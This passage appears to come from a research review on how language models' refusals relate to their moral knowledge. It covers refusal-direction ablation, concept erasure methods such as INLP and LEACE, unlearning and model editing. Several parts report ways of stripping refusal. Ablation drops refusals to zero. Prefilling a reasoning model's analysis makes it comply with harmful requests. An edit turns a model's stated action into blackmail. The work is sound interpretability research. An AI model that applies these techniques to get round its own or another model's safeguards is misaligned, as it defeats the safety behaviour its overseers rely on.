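By contrast, the refusal direction's closest equivalent in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with it, about twice the upper limit Reblitz-Richardson would expect by chance. So in OLMo, post-training seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism on top of existing moral knowledge. This division between pretraining and post-training may be less sharp in other models. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which Connor Kissane and others found that pretrained models already refuse fairly often.

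Reblitz-Richardson then removed the refusal direction from OLMo. Refusals on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on 48 moral-judgment questions was nearly unchanged (0.73 against 0.75) and probes for moral content still scored 100%. OLMo stopped refusing these requests but largely kept the moral knowledge these tests measure. However, the result depends on the method of removal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the same direction in a different way, refusals rose from 62% to 78% on a set of 100 harmful requests.

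In another part of that follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Refusals rose from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions left the rate at 62%. This does not test the reverse case, whether refusal survives the loss of moral knowledge, because the model kept that knowledge. Its accuracy on 120 moral-judgment questions was 0.76, compared with 0.74 before. All 100 requests were also harmful, so the model may have become more willing to refuse anything, which would be a change in the criterion *c* rather than in discrimination.

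### The rank sweep

The study's main experiment measured what OLMo's refusal signal responds to, using pairs of similarly worded requests with opposite moral status. One pair, for example, asked for help embezzling from an employer and help managing the employer's funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson ran the model on one request, replaced the content feeding into the decision with content from the other, and recorded how much the refusal signal changed.

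Further swaps replaced only the part of the content that lies along the *k* directions in which moral and neutral text differ most. For each *k*, the transfer *R*(*k*) is the effect of the partial swap divided by the effect of the full swap. If refusal depends on a wide range of moral content, its transfer should keep rising as *k* grows. Reblitz-Richardson also measured *R*(*k*) for the model's moral-judgment signal.

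| Moral directions swapped (*k*) | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

As Reblitz-Richardson swapped more moral content, judgment kept responding, but refusal transfer leveled off near 0.25. Swapping only the harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, so the other moral content appears to add little or nothing to refusal. Swapping the moral subspace without the harm direction moved the refusal signal slightly, but by less than the experiment could reliably detect.

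The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. In the replication pairs alone, the interval for the plateau touches zero. Reblitz-Richardson calculated an overall gap of 0.21 between the judgment and refusal transfers, but the 95% interval, from −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The plateau in refusal therefore has better support than the claim that judgment draws on more moral content than refusal does.

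Most of what moves OLMo's refusal signal remains unidentified, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The harm direction accounts for about a third of the full effect, and 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions. Some of the remainder probably comes from harm that a single direction misses. Maruyama and Pace found that seven categories of harm have related but different directions, with the direction for privacy violations furthest from the others. Some may also come from differences in wording between the paired requests, in which case part of OLMo's refusal depends on proxy cues.

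The experiment also measured a signal rather than actual refusals. OLMo is a poor subject for measuring refusals of this kind because, in a test where the user's intent became steadily more harmful, it refused only about 17% of requests even at the worst level.

### Differences between models

The result was different in Llama, where the moral directions at layer 12 of 32 had a refusal transfer of 0.85 and a judgment transfer of 0.79, while harm alone reached only 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore appears to use broad moral content. At the same layer in OLMo, the figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a smaller gap than in the main experiment.

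Removing refusal also did more damage in Llama. Its accuracy on the 48 moral-judgment questions fell from 0.75 to 0.60, even though its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 90% to 47.5%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.75. The drop in accuracy fits the idea that refusal and moral judgment share content in this model.

Llama also determines early whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson made swaps at layer 16 in 36 pairs of requests that differed slightly in severity. Adding harmful content there raised the refusal signal by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212), but removing it had no clear effect (−0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052). Removing it at layers 8, 12 and 14 did lower the signal. Apparently, refusal was already determined by layer 16 and no longer depended on the harmful content.

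To test whether refusal can survive without harm recognition, researchers have to remove that recognition before the model decides whether to refuse. If they removed it from Llama at layer 16, the model would probably still refuse, because it would already have used its knowledge of harm to decide. That result would not show that refusal is independent of recognizing harm.

Early commitment also explains much of an apparent difference between the two models. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effects of adding and removing harmful content, using a score that is positive when adding has the larger effect and negative when removing does. Llama scored 0.82 at layer 16 but −0.28 at layer 12, where OLMo scored −0.54. The interval for Llama's layer 12 score (−0.47 to 0.03) includes zero, so it is unclear whether the models still differ at that depth.

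Qwen falls in between. Refusal transfer was 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for harm alone, so its refusal seems to depend on more than harm. The gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, but with only 19 pairs the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.25, and Reblitz-Richardson classes the result as indeterminate.

The fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, reasons in writing before it answers. During that reasoning, its refusal direction is more similar to the harm direction than to other moral content (cosines of 0.49 and 0.13), but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swaps on this model, so this is only a correlation. A behavioral test gives more direct evidence. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an analysis that labeled a benign request harmful, the model refused 7 times out of 7 (95% interval 65% to 100%). An analysis that labeled a harmful request acceptable made the model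 comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated.

This suggests that a stated judgment of harm can control whether a reasoning model refuses, regardless of whether the request is actually harmful. However, the paper's example of an analysis that calls a benign request harmful also concludes that the safe action is to decline. The model may have followed that conclusion rather than responded to the described harm. An analysis that described the harm but left the decision to the model would be more informative. Supplying such an analysis could also test a model that has lost harm recognition.

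### Harm recognition in other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a language with less training text. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model, using English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The model's harm directions were nearly the same in all six languages, with an average cosine of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, which is evidence against the explanation that it doesn't recognize the harm in the Indian languages. At the same layer, the harm and refusal directions were nearly unrelated in every language (cosines from 0.04 to 0.15), as Zhao and colleagues had found in other models.

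The researchers then took cases in which the model had complied with a harmful request in an Indian language, and added the harm direction at every step of its reply. The model refused 65% of these requests (interval 50% to 78%), compared with about 13% when a random direction of the same size was added. With the harm direction added, it refused only 4% of benign requests. Presumably, the model had detected some harm in the harmful requests it accepted, but too little to pass its threshold for refusing, and benign requests were much further from that threshold.

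The effect again depended on the layer. Adding the harm signal at layers 5 to 10 caused refusals in 80 to 93% of cases, but adding it at layer 14 did so in only 29%. This supports the view that harm recognition and refusal are separate signals, and that recognition acts before the refusal forms. The replication is only partial because every intervention in the study was meant to increase refusal. Kompella and Mahajan show that a stronger harm signal can cause refusal, but not that refusal would disappear without the signal.

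### Refusals with other causes

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. A model may decline because a question is incomplete, because it lacks an ability, or because the user treats it as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and safety, and most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests. These refusals could easily survive the loss of harm recognition, so a study that mixed them with safety refusals would overestimate how much value-consistent behavior had survived.

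Refusal may also be a model's fallback when something goes wrong. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the weights that models use to write harmful responses. The models' ability to detect and explain harm remained largely intact, but they began to refuse some requests to do so. The researchers suggest that refusal is a natural fallback. If so, damaging a model's knowledge of harm could even raise its refusal rate.

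### Which losses refusal should survive

These experiments suggest that refusal in OLMo should survive losing the category "moral" and most other moral content, because its refusal signal hardly responds to them. Refusal should fail if the model can no longer recognize harm at all, except where proxy cues can trigger it instead. In Llama, losing broad moral content should also weaken refusal, if the loss takes effect before the model has decided whether to refuse. Qwen's results are too uncertain to support a prediction, and for gpt-oss the evidence that refusal depends mainly on harm is only correlational.

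In the sweep, the effects of swapping different parts of the content in OLMo roughly added up, so removing only the one harm direction should shrink the difference between the refusal signals for harmful and harmless requests by about a third. If OLMo still refused harmful requests after that, the most likely explanation would be that it could still recognize harm.

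## Erasing moral concepts from a model's activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a probe can no longer read a chosen concept from them, and the model then continues its computation from the edited activations. If erasure removed all information about harm, the information-theoretic limit would imply, without any experiment, that the model could not refuse harmful requests selectively. Interpreting an erasure experiment therefore requires knowing how much of the concept the eraser removes and what else it damages.

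### Projecting out one direction after another

The simplest eraser ablates a single direction. A small example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first, *x*₁, is 1 for a long request and −1 for a short one. The second, *x*₂, is *x*₁ plus 1 if the request is harmful and *x*₁ minus 1 if it is harmless. (The four points come from *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the eraser in the last column. The story about requests is added here.)

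| Request | Original | One probe direction removed | Two removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, harmful | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Long, harmless | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Short, harmful | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Short, harmless | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

A probe can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones in these activations by computing *x*₂ − *x*₁, so its direction is (−1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves every point onto the line where the two numbers are equal. But on that line, the harmful points still average 0.5 and the harmless ones −0.5. A new probe that labels everything above 1 as harmful gets three of the four requests right.

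Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes such leftovers by repeating the projection. Researchers train a probe, project out its direction, train another probe on what remains, and continue until a new probe does no better than guessing. In the example, the second probe's direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves every point at (0, 0). This erases the harm information, but it also erases the information about length, which had nothing to do with harm.

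The same thing happens at full scale. *LEACE* reports a test of erasing part of speech from BERT, an older language model from Google. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, a probe could still predict a word's part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. A model that has lost nearly half of its dimensions could behave differently for many reasons besides the loss of the concept.

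### The least-squares eraser

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) erases a concept in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It makes the average activation the same for every class, which a theorem shows is necessary and sufficient to stop any linear probe from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train probes, replacing a class's outputs with their average cannot raise the loss. If the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every class the same output, so the original probe's loss cannot be lower than that of a constant guess.

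The formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*])

where:

- *x* is the activation for one input, and E[*X*] is the average activation.
- *W* is a whitening matrix, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It is the pseudoinverse of the square root of their covariance matrix, Σ<sub>XX</sub>.
- *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, and it undoes the whitening. (A pseudoinverse does the work of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.)
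- *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. These are the directions spanned by the columns of *W*Σ<sub>XZ</sub>, where Σ<sub>XZ</sub> holds the covariance of each activation coordinate with each concept label.

Read from right to left, the formula centers the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

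In the example, the average activation is (0, 0). The two numbers have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, and their covariances with harm are 0 and 1. With these values, the formula subtracts (0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₂ − *x*₁ is the harm value. Each point becomes (*x*₁, *x*₁), which removes harm and leaves length unchanged. The average squared change is 1. Setting *x*₂ to zero would also erase harm, but the average squared change would be 2 because this would also discard what *x*₂ contained about length.

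For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes one dimension, and for the 18 parts of speech in the BERT test it removed 17. Erasing moral content probably requires removing more than one. Reblitz-Richardson's six probe directions for areas of morality have an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. If every pair had exactly that cosine, the average direction would account for (1 + 5 × 0.26)/6, or about 38%, of each one's squared length, and removing it would leave about 62%. Projecting out a single "morality direction" would therefore probably leave much moral information in the activations.

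### A concept that survives

LEACE makes the class averages equal, but classes can have the same average and still differ. Suppose four harmful requests have activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and four harmless ones have (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0). No coordinate covaries with harm, so LEACE leaves every point unchanged.

Yet harmfulness is easy to recover, since every harmful point is 3 units from the center and every harmless one is 1 unit away. A later layer could separate them with four simple neurons, two per coordinate, with one firing above 2 and the other below −2. A model with those neurons could refuse all four harmful requests and help with the four harmless ones, even though a linear probe trained in the usual way would fail to detect the concept.

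Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only convex losses, which do not include accuracy. In this example, the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2 separates two harmful points from all the others, so it classifies six of the eight points correctly. Training by cross-entropy would never find that line, but a model could still use it.

Attempts to build erasers that also remove nonlinear traces, which would solve this problem, have been disappointing. Some researchers used kernel methods, which look for the concept in a transformed version of the activations, but an eraser fitted with one transformation did not protect well against classifiers using another. Others trained a network against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the concept, but newly trained adversaries could often still recover it. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear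 classifier without badly damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a concept by erasing it. Researchers run the model up to some layer, erase the concept from the activations there, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the output changes. They also erase randomly chosen directions for comparison, because almost any interference makes a network somewhat worse. If erasing the concept does more damage than erasing random directions, the model presumably used the concept. The same test could be applied to values by erasing the concept of harm and measuring how much the model's refusals change.

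Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe can read a concept generally does not predict how much removing it matters. *LEACE* reports an example in BERT. Earlier work had found that probes read parts of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing them with LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8, and the largest drop in BERT's ability to fill in missing words came at layer 11. So a probe that detects the concept of harm at some layer with 95% accuracy gives little reason to expect that erasing it there would affect refusal.

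The result also depends on the erasure method. With INLP, the largest effect appeared at layer 6. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions and the random control removed only 18, so the comparison could not show whether the effect came from losing the concept or from general damage.

Matching the number of dimensions does not fully solve this. The same researchers erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. For Meta's LLaMA 7B, they measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better:

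| Intervention on LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL, an earlier method | 3.24 |

Linear probes cannot recover the erased concept after either SAL or LEACE, so the extra damage from SAL must come from removing other information. The random control does not show this damage because random directions are mostly unimportant, while directions near an important concept tend to carry other important information. LEACE may also cause some of this damage. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four models in a second family, Pythia, predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would, which seems too large a loss to be explained by missing grammar alone.

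So if a model stopped refusing requests after its concept of harm was erased, the result would be hard to interpret, even if erasing random directions had no effect. A better control would be to erase an unrelated concept that the model also relies on, or to try several erasure methods and trust the result from the least disruptive one.

### When other parts compensate

If refusal survived, the interpretation would also be uncertain, because the rest of the model might compensate for the erasure, for example by rebuilding the signal. An eraser at one layer leaves nonlinear traces, like the distances from the center in the example above, and later layers can turn these into a signal that a linear probe would detect. Concept scrubbing is meant to prevent this by fitting an eraser at each layer, in order from first to last. Each erasure changes the activations that reach the next eraser, so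 fitting them all on the unaltered model could leave part of the concept in place.

A model can also compensate for erasure without any new computation, because language models typically rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), where the first number carries the main harm signal and the second carries a weaker copy. Rescaled to length one, it becomes (0.8, 0.6). If researchers set the first number to zero, the activation becomes (0, 3), which rescales to (0, 1). Removing the main signal has made the rescaled copy two thirds larger, so later layers may respond almost as before.

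Removing components can even strengthen the behavior it was expected to weaken. Liga and colleagues found the neurons whose activity shifted most consistently when a phrase changed from acceptable to unacceptable, and replaced their activity with its average. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", this strengthened the preference for the morally better phrase by 31% in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Other parts of the model may have more than compensated, or these neurons may have been suppressing the preference, and the measurement is consistent with both explanations.

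A study that reports that value-consistent behavior survives erasure should train new probes on the layers after the erasure, up to the point where the model decides. If these probes can detect the concept, the model had a way to recover it, and the surviving behavior is weak evidence that the model can behave this way without the concept.

### Reversing a morality vector

Ablating a moral direction once may do very little, as Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement*. They tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of good, such as a good deed, a good sentence and a valuable object. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, the four versions mentioned irrelevant objects of different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch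 on a nurse's wrist.

People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across these sentences (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality but at no more than about 0.3 with actual prices. The influence was mainly one-way, since grammar and price had almost no effect on the moral ratings. Large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar in this way.

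Cho and colleagues then computed a morality vector, the difference between a model's average activations on 48 morally good and 48 morally bad sentences. Removing the component along this vector did not reliably affect even the model's moral ratings. They therefore subtracted the component twice, which reverses it, and all the "ablation" results they report come from this reversal.

Reversing the vector at every position of a middle layer in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. This drop is surprisingly small, because if the ratings had depended only on this component, reversing it would have reversed the order of the ratings and given a correlation near −0.92. Since the reversal covered every position, later layers could not have used an unaltered copy from another word. The moral information that kept the correlation at 0.68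 must have been in other directions of the same layer. This probably explains why a single ablation had so little effect, and it agrees with the estimate from Reblitz-Richardson's six directions.

The same reversal improved the other ratings. The correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as high as 0.55, and grammar ratings also moved closer to human ratings. Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information had been interfering with these judgments. But the reversed signal was still present, and it may have canceled out moral information that reached the ratings along other directions.

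### Heads that evaluate everything

Liga and colleagues removed components rather than reversing a signal, and compared moral verdicts with verdicts by other standards. Because the comparison depends on the phrases used, five people rated 242 pairs without knowing what kind each was meant to be or what the study expected. The researchers kept a pair if at least four raters picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. Of the 227 remaining pairs, 80 were moral, 107 involved another standard such as prudence or etiquette, and 40 described things or situations, such as a harvest after rain or drought. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a moral matter, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs with other standards averaged 0.2.

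The ten attention heads behind each model's moral verdicts were almost entirely unspecialized for morality. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs with other standards when the prompt ended in "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), and 0.90 times without that word (0.84 to 0.96). When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average over all prompts, the preference for the better phrase fell by a median of 23% for moral pairs, 28% for pairs with other standards, and 25% for descriptions of things. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed as much to the preference for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which don't involve anyone's conduct, as for phrases about imprudent or impolite acts. The heads seem to support judgments of good and bad in general.

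Removing these heads cut the difference in verdicts by more than a third on scenarios from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgment. The scenarios described acts such as teaching a dog to shake hands or smothering a baby. The probability that a random acceptable scenario scored above a random unacceptable one fell from 0.90 to 0.86, from 0.89 to 0.84, or from 0.93 to 0.87, depending on the prompt. The models' verdicts became much weaker, but the models could still tell right from wrong almost as well as before, so even this intervention falls far short of removing value knowledge.

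### Removing the label "moral"

The models could also identify which standard applied. Asked to complete "is a matter of" after a phrase, with five examples to show the format, they in 81 to 92% of cases favored the standard that the human raters had chosen. Their answers reflected more than the topic. Liga and colleagues wrote matched pairs, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The first is a moral matter because it risks harm to someone else, while the second is mainly a matter of prudence. In 84% of these pairs, the median model gave moral words more probability after the moral version than after the other.

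The researchers then removed this label using a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a middle layer which words a model is moving toward. With it, they found the direction that favors moral words over words for the other standards. Removing that direction weakened moral verdicts only slightly in most models and changed verdicts on descriptive pairs by at most 2%.

This erasure was partial because it removed only one direction, at the last position of one layer at a time, so later attention heads could still retrieve information about the category from earlier words. But other ways of removing what distinguishes moral phrases had similarly small effects. Removing sparse-autoencoder features chosen for this purpose weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 10% in some small models, and silencing a few hundred selected neurons weakened them by 5 to 9% in four Llama models. In other models, these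 removals had no effect specific to moral pairs. Evaluation appears to depend little on the label, whichever of these methods is used to remove it.

### Verdicts and choices

Both studies measured models' verbal judgments of conduct. Cho and colleagues collected numerical ratings, and Liga and colleagues compared the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and "wrong". Liga and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the chat format in which these models normally refuse or help.

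Neither study measured conduct directly, but Liga and colleagues came closest by showing a model both versions of a phrase as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option". Removing the evaluation heads reduced the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. However, it had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. Two of those six, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, also lost the ability to tell which option contained a given word, so the damage in those models was not specific to evaluation. In two other models, the preference for the better option grew. Removing the evaluation heads, which weakened the models' verdicts, therefore did not reliably weaken their choices, even in this simple test.

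## Unlearning and editing moral knowledge in the weights

Unlearning retrains a model's weights to try to remove knowledge entirely, whereas concept erasure leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers have used unlearning with some success to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and the contents of novels.

No published study appears to have unlearned a model's moral concepts and then measured how the model behaved. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) is related, but it removed deceptive behavior, not the knowledge that deception is wrong. It also describes how honesty training can leave an assistant unable to keep a surprise or stay in character. Such training may suppress deception in general without teaching the model when deception is wrong.

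### Two sets of text and two losses

Unlearning usually requires a forget set, which is text containing the target knowledge, and a retain set, which is text representing what the model should keep. The training objective has one part for each. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which applies both parts to the activations at one layer. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss as

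*L* = *L*<sub>F</sub> + *αL*<sub>R</sub>

*L*<sub>F</sub> = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖*M*(*t*) − *cu*‖²], averaged over forget texts

*L*<sub>R</sub> = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²], averaged over retain texts

where:

- *M*(*t*) is the activation of the model in training at word *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) is the original model's activation there.
- *u* is a random direction of length one, which stays fixed during training, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go.
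- *α* sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The first part of RMU's training loss pushes the activations for every word of a forget text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for retain texts where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lowers the model's confidence in its next word, so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. That fits the earlier finding that a model treated with RMU answered most questions about hazardous biology incorrectly and almost never refused them.

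ELM (erasure of language memory), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, works on the model's predictions instead. It relies on the model's own sense of what an expert would write. For each point in a forget text, the researchers compute how likely the original model thinks each next word is, first with no introduction, then after a prompt saying that the writer is an expert on the subject, and then after one saying that the writer is a novice. The target probability of a word *w* is

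*P*<sub>new</sub>(*w*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × [*P*(*w* | novice) / *P*(*w* | expert)]<sup>*η*</sup>

where *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that only two words are possible, and that the technical one has a probability of 40% normally, 60% for an expert and 20% for a novice. With *η* = 1, its weight becomes 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.13, and the other word's becomes 0.6 × 0.8/0.4 = 1.2. After rescaling, the technical word's probability has fallen from 40% to 10%. The researchers train the model to match these new probabilities on the forget set and its old ones on the retain set.

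Gandikota and colleagues compared RMU and ELM on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. For the open model Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 30.5%, and ELM lowered it to 29.7%. Neither method lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than two points. The model wrote more fluently about the erased subject after ELM than after RMU. ELM was also more effective on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, lowering biology accuracy from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU lowered it to 46.2%.

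Neither objective, at least in its present form, would remove harm recognition. If researchers used harmful requests as the forget set and harmless ones as the retain set, successful RMU training would move all the harmful requests to one point and leave the harmless ones alone, so a probe could separate them more easily than before. Li and colleagues found that linear probes could barely recover the correct answers to WMDP questions after unlearning, but the treated model must still recognize the subject of a question to go wrong only on that subject.

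ELM has a further problem when applied to values. The equivalent of a novice would be a writer with no sense of right and wrong, and a language model would probably base its imitation of such a writer on villains and criminals. Training toward that imitation might teach the model to approve of cruelty, which would reverse its moral knowledge without removing it. The training would also teach the model to write like such a person, so if the model then behaved badly, the training itself could be the cause, whether or not the moral knowledge had been removed.

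### Why ethics is a harder target

To remove biosecurity knowledge, Li and colleagues could collect relevant papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 passages from the novels. Knowledge of right and wrong, however, is spread across many kinds of text, including news reports about fraud, complaints about rude waiters and quarrels in novels. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), models acquire an organized set of moral concepts from human text during pretraining.

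The forget and retain sets would therefore overlap. Li and colleagues found that their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, since training on similar text could restore the removed knowledge. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to those targeted for removal. Removing ethics might similarly damage the subjects closest to it, which include law, psychology, medicine and most of fiction.

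*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that after RMU-type unlearning, a single word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an otherwise harmless question. This matters little if the word is the name of a virus, but a forget set about harm would include words like "hurt", "steal" and "kill", which also appear in harmless questions about sore knees, baseball and computer processes. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU-type methods disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though different kinds of knowledge share parts of the activation space.

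A model could also work out a removed moral rule from its remaining knowledge. If it knows that arsenic kills, that people want to live and that families grieve, it has most of what it needs to conclude that poisoning someone is bad. It couldn't recover the forgotten name of a fictional school this way.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, show how much moral judgment a model can produce without explicit teaching. They took models that had only been pretrained and used an algorithm that searches for a mutually consistent set of moral labels, without any human labels. This method outperformed ordinary pretrained models and chatbots on two moral-judgment benchmarks, and training on its labels worked at least as well as training on human ones. The models had kept all their moral knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that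 a model could rebuild it after unlearning. It does suggest that removing explicit moral teaching would leave a great deal of moral knowledge in place. Removing facts about suffering as well would make reconstruction harder, but it would also make the model bad at comforting a grieving person, for reasons unrelated to motivation.

### Edited judgments and edited actions

Researchers can edit a single association, such as the link between an act and a moral judgment of it, instead of removing a whole subject. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Behavior Editing. One form changes what the model says it would do in a given scenario. In an example with a security guard who sees someone shoplifting, the edit changes the answer from apprehending the thief to blackmailing him. The other form changes the model's moral judgment of a given act.

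This is nearly the right design for testing whether conduct follows knowledge. One could change a model's judgment of blackmail and then ask what it would do as the guard, but the published article does not report that comparison. Its benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. The researchers edited behavior using the two datasets that offer a choice of actions, and edited judgments using the other eight, which ask for verdicts on acts. They measured each kind of edit on its own kind of dataset.

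Edits to moral judgments and edits to stated actions both worked well, especially when the researchers changed the weights rather than only adding instructions to the prompt. A single edit could also shift a model's answers across many other scenarios. Huang, Tan and colleagues found that editing judgments changed other judgments about as much as editing stated actions changed other stated actions, but this doesn't show whether changing judgments affects stated actions, or the reverse. The "behavior" was also only an answer about a hypothetical situation, and the edits replaced one verdict with another rather than removing a model's moral knowledge.

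In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) looked more closely at how far an edited judgment spreads. They generated over 1,200 edits covering four ethical theories, mostly with GPT-4, and applied them to GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. One edit changed the model's completion for cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They reworded the prompts to see whether the new verdict still appeared.

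ROME, which locates a fact in particular weights and changes it there, succeeded essentially every time on the original prompt. Its score was 0.79 when the researchers reworded the verb, for example from "demonstrates" to "showcases", and 0.27 when they reworded the act itself. So the edit had mostly changed the model's response to a phrase and left its judgment of the act largely intact. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices alongside the original weights, scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the same two tests.

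Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are. Their results are consistent with that, but they may also reflect a limitation of ROME, which attaches an edit to a particular phrase. Here that phrase was the description of the act, and the reworded prompts no longer contained it. An edit to a fact could fail on reworded prompts for the same reason. Tests of whether good conduct survives an edit should therefore check reworded cases too. A model that no longer calls "cheating on an exam" dishonest may still recognize "copying a classmate's answers" as dishonest, so its good conduct after the edit would be unsurprising.

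### Toxic language and dangerous facts

Methods that work on facts may not transfer to more evaluative knowledge. Atil and colleagues compared unlearning dangerous knowledge with unlearning toxic language in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Applying the objective designed for dangerous knowledge to toxic text reduced toxicity in the models' output by only 2 to 3%.

They then trained toxicity probes at nine layers, three each in the early, middle and late parts of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of probe directions from different layers had cosines below 0.5, so a single direction could not have covered the whole network. The new forget loss takes the squared component of each toxic text's activation along each chosen layer's probe direction and sums these values over the layers. Training the models to reduce this sum lowered toxicity by 6 to 24%, but they also lost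 some general knowledge, which offset much of the gain. On a score that multiplies lack of toxicity by retained knowledge, Llama rose from 0.34 to 0.43, while the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03.

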